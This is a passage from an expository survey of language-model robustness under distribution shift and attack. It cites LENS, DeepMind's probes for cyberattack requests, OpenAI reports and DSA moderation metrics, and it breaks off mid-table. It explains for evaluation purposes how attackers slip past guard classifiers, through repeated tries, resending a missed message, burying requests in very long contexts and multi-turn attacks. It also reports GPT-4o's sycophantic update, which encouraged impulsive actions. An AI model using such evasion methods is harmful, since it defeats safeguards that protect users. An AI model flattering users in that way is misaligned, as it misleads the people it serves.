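R_nat(f) = E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

This is the deployment error that reweighting a test set estimates, and every input counts in proportion to how often users send it.

Adversarial risk counts the worst allowed variant of each input instead of the input itself:

R_adv(f) = E_q[max ℓ(f(x′), y)], with the maximum over all x′ in A(x)

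The set A(x) contains x and every variant of it that the definition allows, all with the same correct answer y. The worst variant depends on the model, so finding it takes either knowledge of the model or many tries against it. Zhao notes that adversarial risk is never lower than ordinary risk, and that the allowed changes are part of its definition. For images, researchers usually allow any change below a fixed size. Text has no equally natural measure of size, so someone has to decide which rewordings keep the same meaning, and adversarial error rates based on different decisions aren't comparable.

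Suppose there are 100 harmful requests, each with ten equally common wordings. A guard catches every wording of 50 requests and misses one wording of each of the other 50. Its natural miss rate is 5% and its adversarial miss rate is 50%. If each missed wording accounted for 1% of the messages making that request, the natural rate would fall to 0.5%, but the adversarial rate would still be 50%.

Out-of-distribution detection is evaluated separately because it decides whether the model should answer an input or pass it to a person or another fallback. The evaluation measures the share of familiar inputs that the detector turns away and the share of unfamiliar inputs that it lets through. Neither rate depends on whether the model's answer would have been right. Bansal and Mishra's guards classified messages well in languages absent from their fine-tuning data, yet a perfect detector of unfamiliar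 languages would have turned them all away.

Some researchers also measure how little a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this stability from resistance to the worst-case attack. A stable model can still be inaccurate, since a guard model that labels every message safe is perfectly stable but misses every harmful one.

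### Accidental and chosen changes of the same size

Zhao describes a classifier that combines many weak cues. Suppose there are 100 independent cues, each averaging 0.2 in the direction of the right answer, with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean also averages 0.2, but its standard deviation is 0.1, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

If every cue changes by 0.4 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel out and accuracy stays at about 97%. If someone makes changes of the same size but points them all against the right answer, the mean falls to −0.2 and accuracy to 2.3%.

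But the effects of natural changes don't always cancel out. A new community of users may share many expressions that a toxicity classifier associates with abuse, so many cues would wrongly point toward abuse at once. A natural shift can therefore do as much damage as an attack, even though nobody has searched for a combination of changes that causes errors.

### Repeated attempts

A model that fails on 1 input in 1,000 has a natural error rate of 0.1%. Someone who can try n variants, each with an independent 0.1% chance of failure, finds at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

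| Variants tried | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Real variants of a request aren't independent, because they share a subject and often much of their wording. Suppose 1% of requests have a 10% failure rate among their variants and the other 99% never fail. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, but the chance of finding a failure in 1,000 tries at a randomly chosen request is now only about 1%, because most requests have no failing variant. For a given average, unequal failure rates always lower this chance, since extra tries add little for requests that already fail easily.

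Someone who can choose the request is in a much better position. On one of the vulnerable requests, ten tries are enough for a 65% chance of success. A person who learns from each failed attempt may need fewer still. So 63% may be far too high for a random request and far too low for a well-chosen one. (Sending the identical message again gives a new chance only if the system's output is random. A classifier with fixed scores and a fixed threshold returns the same verdict every time.)

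Ordinary users also send many messages between them. At an error rate of 0.1%, a million messages produce about 1,000 errors, even if no one is looking for them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each query produces an unwanted behaviour. The risk is often concentrated in a few queries, and the highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on 900, came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. Such forecasts are useful for planning, though the margin is wide.

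An attacker who finds one message that a fixed classifier misses can also send it repeatedly, raising the failure rate on their own traffic from 0.1% to 100%.

### One message under three headings

If a classifier was trained only on English, a complaint that a bilingual customer writes in a mix of Spanish and English is an example of natural shift. If someone else sends the same mix because they have noticed that the classifier misses it, the input is adversarial. A message in a language absent from the training data is out-of-distribution, regardless of who sends it or why.

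| | Why the input arrives | How often it occurs | What follows a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shift | A user has something to say | At a rate that a sample of traffic can estimate | Users mostly write as before, so the gain lasts until usage changes |
| Adversarial | The model fails on it | As often as somebody chooses to send it | The sender looks for another failure |
| Out-of-distribution | Any reason | Hardly ever in the source data, at any rate in deployment | With enough new training examples, the input becomes familiar |

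These categories can overlap. A natural shift may introduce out-of-distribution inputs, as when a service opens in a new country. An adversarial input may be an ordinary English sentence that the classifier misclassifies. The synthetic prompts that combine many languages are adversarial only if someone selects them for their effect on the model.

The benefit of a fix depends partly on whether people respond by trying more inputs. Suppose retraining cuts the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01%. Ordinary users see a tenth as many errors. Someone searching for a failure still has a 9.5% chance of finding one in 1,000 independent tries, and a 63% chance in 10,000, the same chance that 1,000 tries gave before the fix. The search now takes ten times as many tries, which may be enough to discourage some people.

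Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) divides the field by intent, calling deliberate manipulation adversarial and unexpected real-world use out-of-distribution. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar division and lists mixed-language input under out-of-distribution, which would include the bilingual customer. It also mentions typing errors as an adversarial tool, although most typing errors are accidents. A benchmark's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate how its inputs were chosen.

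### Whether the two kinds of robustness go together

If models that withstand attacks also coped well with new users, one test could partly stand in for the other. An early study of this in language models dates from December 2024. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested Llama 2 in two sizes and Mixtral 8x7B on two adversarial datasets and two that they assumed were out-of-distribution. They also tried two ways of cleaning up or rewriting inputs before the model answers. One of these was designed against attacks, and had the following effect on accuracy:

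| | Altered prompts, before | Altered prompts, after | Product reviews, before | Product reviews, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7% | 61.5% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 77.4% | 58.3% | 75.7% | 80.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 80.2% | 85.5% | 80.7% | 84.7% |

The defence worsened both Llama models' results on the adversarial prompts and improved them on the product reviews. Yang, Tab and colleagues fitted a line to each model's scores across all the datasets and methods. They report no relation for the 7B model, a negative one for the 13B model and a positive one for Mixtral.

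These slopes are very weak evidence. Each dataset supplied only three or four scores per model, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One dataset had 100 medical cases and another had 300 reviews, all between 150 and 160 characters long. One accuracy of 60% looks like a misprint, because the recall beside it is 16% and accuracy equals recall everywhere else in that table. The researchers say that a single benchmark strongly influenced their conclusion.

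In a much larger comparison, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 language models in English and found a positive correlation of 0.75 between adversarial and out-of-distribution scores (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.83). The out-of-distribution test rewrites texts for sentiment analysis in styles such as Shakespearean or biblical English and adds typing errors. The adversarial test uses altered versions of standard language-understanding tasks.

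However, the two tests overlap considerably. Both include sentiment analysis and misspellings. General ability may account for much of the rest, since the same study found a correlation of 0.73 between avoiding false statements and writing secure code. Those skills have little in common except that better models tend to be better at both. A fairer test would first remove the effect of ordinary accuracy, as effective robustness does.

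A few broken models could also raise the correlation. Deniz and colleagues examined one model that had learned to imitate another model's answers. Its adversarial score was 2.6, compared with 56.9 for the model it started from. Guessing would score far higher on tasks with two or three possible labels, so this model probably often failed to give a usable answer, which would lower its score on almost any test.

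More fundamentally, the adversarial test uses a fixed set of inputs that fooled earlier models, rather than inputs chosen separately for each of the 121 models. The score is therefore an average over difficult inputs, not an estimate of R_adv.

A separate set of tests measured whether the models refused harmful requests under attack, and one of these tests did adapt its prompts to the model. Scores on these tests do not show the same positive relation. Llama 3.3 70B scored 88.6 on the out-of-distribution test and 47.8 on resisting attacks, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.1 and 98.8. Across the 20 models with the best overall results, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.45. The true relation may well be closer to zero, because choosing models by their overall score tends to create negative correlations and several of the 20 belong to one family.

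A model's resistance to attack also varies widely by kind of attack, which its average does not show. The gap between a model's best and worst categories averaged 47.0 points for attacks on refusals, compared with 13.6 points for the out-of-distribution test.

The clearest difference between accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs and accuracy on adversarial inputs comes from image models. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 models through fine-tuning with seven methods. They generated new adversarial inputs against each model as it changed, which comes much closer to measuring R_adv. With several methods on one object-recognition dataset, ordinary accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps, while accuracy on adversarial inputs peaked at about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%. When they trained models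 on one style of image and tested them on others, accuracy on the new styles closely followed ordinary accuracy and did not decline in this way.

They infer that different mechanisms drive the two kinds of robustness. The two measurements used different datasets, and findings on images may not apply to text. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a fine-tuned model with good accuracy on new users has kept its resistance to attack.

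### The case for one problem

A model can fail under both natural shift and adversarial inputs because it relies on cues that have no bearing on the answer. The support-ticket classifier that relies on "production server" fails on tickets from home users, and anyone could exploit it by adding the phrase to a trivial ticket. Removing that reliance would prevent both failures.

The mathematics can also cover both at once. *Distributionally robust optimisation* minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within a distance ρ of a known one:

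min over f of max E_q′[ℓ(f(x), y)], with the maximum over all q′ within distance ρ of q

A model with a low worst-case loss over all shifts up to a given distance does well on every natural shift and under every attack within that distance. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) applies this framework to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. In its theory, the largest tolerable shift grows with the square root of one measure of the model's capacity, so four times the capacity allows twice the shift. The number of extra examples needed grows with the square of the shift's size.

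ρ is hard to choose. An attack may change a few characters, while a move from English to Hindi changes nearly every word. A ρ large enough to include the move to Hindi would also include many distributions that no deployment will produce, and training would have to account for the worst of them. The domain-adaptation bound is loose for a similar reason.

Training on worst-case inputs can improve performance under natural shift if those inputs are drawn from variants that resemble the natural changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes image classifiers trained on hard examples from a learned model of natural variation. The classifiers also performed well under stronger variation than their training data contained. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, recommends adversarial training to improve performance on shifted data, and cites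 a method that improved language models' results in most of the settings tested.

### The case against

Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on a misleading cue. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse a linear classifier with two features, a core feature that always matches the label and a cue that usually does. If τ is the weight on the cue relative to the core feature, accuracy is

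Φ((m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly the core feature and the cue separate the two labels, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The plus sign applies where the cue matches the label and the minus sign where it doesn't. With m₁ = m₂ = 4 and a cue that matches 95% of the time in training, the results are:

| Weight on the cue (τ) | Cue matches | Cue fails | Source data (95% match) | Shifted data (50% match) |
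|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.3 | 99.4% | 91.0% | 98.9% | 95.2% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 97.3% | 74.9% |

Ordinary training would produce a τ near 0.3, which gives the best score on the source data. If adversarial changes to the training inputs weaken the core feature more than the cue, the new classifier will put more weight on the cue. A rise in τ to 1 would lower the score by about 20 points on the shifted data but by less than 2 points on the source data.

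Earlier work had described this as a general trade-off. Wang and colleagues found exceptions when the allowed change was the same for every feature. In that case, adversarial training improved accuracy on shifted data if the cue was only moderately reliable in training, or if the cue was highly reliable but the core feature was easier to learn. These results come from linear models and synthetic data, and a developer rarely knows which cues a language model uses or how easy each is to learn. But they show that adversarial training can either improve or worsen performance under natural shift.

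Experiments on language models have mostly measured side effects on ordinary tasks, with mixed results. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), adversarial training made models such as BERT and GPT-2 harder to attack but slightly less accurate on unaltered inputs. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to protect the interests of the person it acts for improved on four unrelated benchmarks, for example from 88.9% to 92.6% on school mathematics problems, though this was a single training run. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on altered data changed the success rate of attacks by at most 5 percentage points, in no consistent direction, so it didn't reliably protect the models.

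None of these three experiments tested the trained task on a new population of users. A developer who adds adversarial training to a guard therefore has to measure separately how it affects the guard's performance on natural deployment messages, including the false-positive rate on harmless ones.

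## User logs and reports from deployed systems

Few people outside the companies that run chatbots can see real user messages. Researchers rely on a handful of public collections of real conversations, which seldom include correct answers. The companies know more about how their own systems perform, but they decide what to publish.

### Training on one group's prompts and serving another's

Seegmiller and Preum measured how WildChat prompts differ between periods and places, and tested how those differences affect fine-tuned models. Their method, LENS, uses about 479,000 English conversations, keeping only the user's first message and an OpenAI model's reply from each. They fine-tuned models on one group's prompts and replies, then tested them on another group's prompts.

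| | Training prompts | Target prompts | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | All periods up to some date | A later period | 64 |
| User group | One of eight groups, such as early, light users | Another group | 56 |
| Place | One of nine places, such as Tokyo | Another place | 72 |

The 27 training sets contained 10,000 prompts each (5,000 for places). Three base models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B) were each fine-tuned separately on every set, which produced 81 models.

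Each setting also had an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data from the target setting, excluding the test prompts. The two models answered the same 100 target prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. Both models had the same pre-training, amount of data and training procedure, so the comparison isolates the effect of where the fine-tuning prompts came from.

### How MAUVE measures the difference between two sets of prompts

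MAUVE compares two collections of text in four steps:

1. Turn each text into a vector. Seegmiller and Preum averaged the language model's own last-layer activations for 1,000 prompts from each side.
2. Group the vectors into clusters and record what share of each collection falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, P and Q.
3. Form mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q for values of λ between 0 and 1. For each mixture, compute KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R), which measure how poorly R describes P and Q.
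4. Plot the points (e^(−c·KL(Q‖R)), e^(−c·KL(P‖R))), where c is a scaling constant, and take the area under the curve.

The score is 1 for identical histograms and close to 0 for histograms with nothing in common. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other, so a score near 0.96 means no measurable shift.

Prompts from two places could have a good deal in common and still score 0.05, the average between places, because the score isn't the percentage of prompts that are alike. Suppose two collections share some clusters in equal proportions and have nothing else in common. With the usual constant of c = 5, an overlap of 80% gives a score of 0.50, 60% gives 0.17 and 40% gives 0.05.

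### What a 73% loss means

These are the results of the comparisons with the oracle, averaged over the three base models:

| | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise their results as a "73% average loss" in performance. This means that the model lost 73% of paired comparisons, averaged over all settings, not that its accuracy fell by 73%. If one model's answers all deserved 8 out of 10 and the oracle's all deserved 8.5, the first model would lose 100% of the comparisons despite being only slightly worse. Two equally good models that never tied would each lose 50%.

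The effect of time is small by this measure. Excluding ties, the oracle won about 54% of the comparisons, though losses tended to grow as the gap between training and use got longer. The design limits how large the effect could be, because the oracle's training data cover all periods up to and including the target one. For the eighth period, only about an eighth of its training prompts come from the target period.

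The results for user groups and places are far more lopsided. Better training data from one place can't explain them, because each place served as both a source and a target. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo and California each usually lost on the other place's prompts. Still, it's surprising that 5,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary requests make one model better than its counterpart on nearly every prompt.

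Repeated prompts could be part of the reason. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent variations of the same template. They removed exact duplicates, but an oracle could still have trained on near copies of the test prompts, perhaps from the same people. This would help a service with returning users, but it wouldn't show that instruction following fails to transfer.

Seegmiller and Preum compared separate random samples from the same group using MAUVE, but they don't report comparing two models trained on such samples. Without that control, it's hard to tell how often a model would lose with no shift. They also used a single language model as the judge.

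MAUVE, which measures how much two sets of text overlap, didn't predict losses well across the three kinds of shift (time, region and user group). Tokyo and California had a score of 0.54, the same as the average for shifts in time, but the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California's, compared with 44% for shifts in time. User groups overlapped more than time periods did, but models lost twice as often when the user group changed as when the period did. Within each kind of shift, less overlap often went with more losses.

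LENS tests chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on English opening messages from a version of WildChat without toxic conversations, so it provides no evidence about guard models, later turns or language switching. The English filter missed some messages, since one of the Paris prompts that Seegmiller and Preum print is in French. Language may therefore account for part of the difference between places.

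### Whose conversations the logs contain

Conversations collected in other ways differ from WildChat's. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots made public through share links. These averaged 4.62 turns, compared with 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where people try out models. Replies averaged 1,115 tokens, compared with 216 in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

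OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in SHARECHAT and 6.05% in WildChat. The guard from the first section, which catches 90% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones, would have a precision of about 73% at the first rate and 85% at the second. (This treats the tool's flags as the truth. A second toxicity detector gave substantially different rates on SHARECHAT.)

Yan and colleagues argue that shared conversations are more authentic because the users didn't know researchers would study them. But people choose which conversations to share, and probably leave out embarrassing ones. Average conversation length also varies between services, from 5.28 turns for ChatGPT to 1.41 for Perplexity, a search-based assistant. A developer can use these collections to find kinds of input that a test lacks, but shouldn't treat any of them as a sample of another service's traffic.

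According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage increases in their share since July 2023.

Even a perfectly reliable English safety test would leave out the main language of most ChatGPT users. The figures don't measure how often people switch languages, because they assign each user to a single one. Someone who writes 60% of their messages in English and 40% in Spanish counts as an English user. The figures also cover only individual plans, and OpenAI warns that its usage data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

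People can also change how they use a service. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The task count is cumulative, so it overstates how much a typical day's use changes. But developers still have reason to expect new kinds of task even from a stable group of users.

### Finding a short attack in a very long prompt

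LENS stops after the first message, so it can't show the effect of length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this effect on classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These classifiers are probes, which read the activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash already computes when it processes a prompt. Running a second language model over every request could double the cost of the service, but a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much.

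A probe computes a score for each token, then has to combine the scores into one verdict on the whole prompt. Write y_j for the processed activation of token j and s_j = v·y_j for its score, where v is a learned vector. Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of combining the scores:

- Averaging gives every token the same weight: (1/n) Σ s_j.
- Attention takes a weighted average, Σ e^(q·y_j) s_j / Σ e^(q·y_j), in which the learned vector q determines which tokens count most.
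- Maximum pooling uses the highest score, max s_j. Their version, MultiMax, adds up the maxima from several sets of learned weights, called heads.
- Rolling windows take the attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens, then the highest of these averages.

Suppose an attack consists of 50 tokens that each score 4, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags prompts whose combined score is above 0. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, plain averaging gives −0.75 and misses the attack, while attention that weights each attack token 148 times as heavily as each other token gives 3.4 and catches it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the attack tokens receive under 1% of the total attention weight, so the attention score falls to −0.96 and the probe misses the attack. Using the highest token score instead gives 4 and catches the attack in both prompts.

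But maximum pooling is more prone to false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt triggers the probe 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000 tokens.

### How the probes performed

Kramár and colleagues deliberately left some kinds of prompt out of training:

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
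|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Short harmless traffic | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless questions about security | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn conversations | yes | no | yes |
| Long contexts | no | no | yes |
| Jailbreaks (attacks reworded to avoid detection) | no | no | yes |

No prompt appears in more than one split, and even familiar kinds of prompts differ between splits. For example, the harmless short traffic in the training set comes from one Google product, while that in the validation and test sets comes from another. The validation set contains no coding prompts, and the test set contains only coding prompts.

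Kramár and colleagues made long prompts by adding whole code repositories to short requests. The harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

They chose each probe's threshold on the validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare in practice. These are some of the resulting error rates:

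| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long contexts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Trained with attention, used with the maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
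| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long-context ones. A test on short prompts couldn't have revealed this gap. (Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes raise false alarms on long contexts, but in their results the probe raised none and missed attacks instead.) Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller language model used as a classifier, also did poorly, missing 55% of the long-context attacks.

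Training on long contexts reduced the attention probe's miss rate to 1.3% but took 22 times as much compute, because the activations for long prompts don't fit in the training hardware's memory. Rolling windows nearly matched that rate without any long training examples. Two of the alternatives based on the maximum caught every long-context attack, but they also flagged 44% and 82% of the harmless long prompts, which would make them useless on long inputs.

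Small differences in the table mean little. Nearly all the published miss rates for long-context attacks match whole numbers of misses out of 231 prompts, so the gap between 1.3% and 3.0% is about four prompts, while the gap between 3.0% and 87.9% is about 196. Kramár and colleagues also combine each classifier's errors into a single weighted score. The separate error rates are safer to rely on, because the published scores fit them only if a missed attack has a weight of 2, and the stated weight is 5.

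The probes that solved the length problem still missed many multi-turn attacks. The rolling-window probe missed 26%, and the attention probe trained on long contexts missed 29%. The intent in these attacks becomes clear only over several messages, so there may be no ten-token window that reveals it. The training set also contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones.

A developer who tested only on in-distribution data could have chosen the wrong design. On twelve public datasets with no shift between training and test data, using the activations of a different model, the plain attention probe was about as good as the alternatives. Trying more random seeds helped much less than changing the design. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds. Picking the seed with the best validation score typically lowered the weighted test error by 0.3 percentage points,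 while replacing the averaging probe with the best design lowered it by 3.9 points.

Combining a probe with a language model gave the lowest error of the methods tested. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This costs about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything, though the error bars are wide.

Google has since put probes of this kind into production, and Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the deployment. But their error rates come from offline tests built to resemble production, and they don't report how many attacks the deployed probes miss. A coding request padded to nearly the maximum length is also an extreme case, so the results provide little evidence about prompts of intermediate length.

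### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. OpenAI also says that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, so content it meant to block got through.

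A company has little reason to invent such a problem, so the statement is good evidence that the weakness exists. But it contains no error rates and no definition of a long conversation.

An average over typical conversations would hardly show that safeguards fail more often in long ones. Suppose safeguards fail in 1% of short conversations and 10% of long ones, and 2% of conversations are long. The overall failure rate is then 1.18%, close to the rate for short conversations alone, even though long conversations account for 17% of the failures. A developer has to report results by conversation length to notice the difference.

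OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that safe-response performance improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others in internal tests where the risk became clear only over a long conversation. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the first figure means that the share of safe responses rose by half, the share was at most 67% before. OpenAI's earlier estimate of over 95% reliability in long conversations would then have to come from a different, probably easier test. Such estimates are hard to interpret without knowing which conversations were tested.

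The same work covers warning signs spread across separate conversations, which a guard that reads one conversation at a time can't detect. Another model now writes short notes about serious safety concerns, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained errors. OpenAI reports improvements with GPT-5.5 Instant of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others, but again doesn't give the starting rates.

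### The sycophancy rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the checks before release had found:

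- Offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.
- The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.
- None of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

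Unfamiliar inputs can't fully explain why the model did well in tests and badly after release, because the A/B test used real users with their own messages. The test recorded ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model, but it didn't measure the problem itself. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. A model trained partly to win approval would be expected to do well on a test that measures approval, so the test wasn't independent of the training.

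The test may also have been too short. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who enjoys one flattering answer may come to distrust the model after a month of them.

The topics people raised had also shifted naturally. OpenAI says that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year before and which hadn't been a primary focus. Flattery matters more in advice about whether to leave a marriage than in help with a spreadsheet. But OpenAI gives no figures for this shift, and its early assessment was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem in combination. The episode is therefore better evidence that tests can measure the wrong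 thing than that a change in inputs caused the failure.

Monitoring after release caught the problem quickly. The rollout finished on a Friday, OpenAI clearly saw the problem by Sunday, and the full rollback started on Monday. But many users could see this fault at once. A fault that affected only Burmese speakers, or only very long conversations, would probably produce fewer complaints and take longer to find.

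### Accuracy reports under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, requires providers to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated content moderation, according to the European Commission. Very large platforms must break these figures down by official EU language. Since July 2025, providers have had to collect the data for a common template, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). The first reports in this format were due in February 2026. Snap's report (2026), for example, has a separate file on automated moderation.

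These reports should be valuable because they concern real posts in many languages, but an accuracy figure can mean several things. Suppose users post a million messages in one language, and 10,000 of them break the rules. The platform's system removes 8,000 messages, of which 7,200 break the rules. Users appeal 600 removals, and the platform reverses 200.

| Possible definition of accuracy | Result |
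|---|---|
| Share of all messages handled correctly | 99.6% |
| Share of removals not reversed on appeal | 97.5% |
| Share of removals that were correct (precision) | 90% |
| Share of rule-breaking messages removed (recall) | 72% |
| Share of appeals rejected | 67% |

All five figures describe the same system on the same messages. Two platforms that chose different definitions could report figures 30 points apart even if their systems performed equally well.

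Measures based on appeals are especially misleading for comparing languages. If speakers of another language appealed a fifth as often, perhaps because they found the process harder to follow, the platform would reverse 40 removals instead of 200. The share of removals not reversed would rise from 97.5% to 99.5%, even though the system made just as many mistakes. Appeals against removals also don't cover harmful messages that the system left online.

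The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through internal complaint systems. Appeals therefore correct many mistakes, but 30% isn't the error rate for moderation as a whole, because users are more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong.

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, the DSA Observatory, which studies how the Digital Services Act works in practice, criticises the lack of measures such as precision and recall. It notes that independent experts commissioned by Facebook asked for both in 2019 and warned against using reversals on appeal as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally.

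Even a shared definition wouldn't make platforms fully comparable. The Commission says that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions. Each platform therefore decides which answers are right, and a strict, simple rule is easier to apply accurately than a subtle one. Platforms also differ in the kinds of content they carry and the proportion that breaks the rules.

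The language breakdown also has gaps. Checkstep, which sells moderation software, argues in *User languages and the Digital Services Act* that platforms should classify posts by the language of the content, not the user's location. A post in two languages has no obvious place in such a breakdown, and Arabic, one of the leading languages on ChatGPT, isn't an official EU language.

Comparing languages within one platform's report avoids some of these problems, provided the platform uses the same rules and method for every language. The platform would also have to check messages that its system did not remove, since it can't calculate recall from removals alone. If 1% of messages break the rules, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 that do, which is enough to estimate a recall of 72% to within about 9 percentage points. Doing this for all 24 official EU languages would take 240,000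 labelled messages per platform.

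## Estimating and monitoring performance without new labels

A model is often in use before anyone has labelled its deployment messages. Until labels are available, an operator can estimate the model's accuracy from the text of the messages, the model's confidence in its answers, and how often other models give the same answers. These estimates depend on assumptions that the operator can check only with labels.

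### Measuring calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it picks. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

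Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. For 1,000 messages, the bins might look like this:

| Confidence | Messages | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 96% | 90% | 6 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5 points. No bin is underconfident, so the ECE also equals the difference between the mean confidence (84%) and the overall accuracy (79.5%).

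If a model stayed well calibrated in deployment, the operator could estimate its accuracy from its mean confidence, without labels. But calculating expected calibration error (ECE) takes labels, so at first the operator knows it only for the source data. A low ECE also doesn't mean that confidence helps find errors. A model that was right 79.5% of the time and gave every answer a confidence of 79.5% would have an ECE of 0, but its confidence wouldn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

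### How calibration changes under shift

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models fine-tuned to return a probability for each possible answer, on tasks such as detecting intent, choosing a tool and recognising harmful requests. They compared the models' answers to the same questions in English and 13 other languages. For each model, they also found the confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, and applied it to the other languages. These are some of the results:

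| | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
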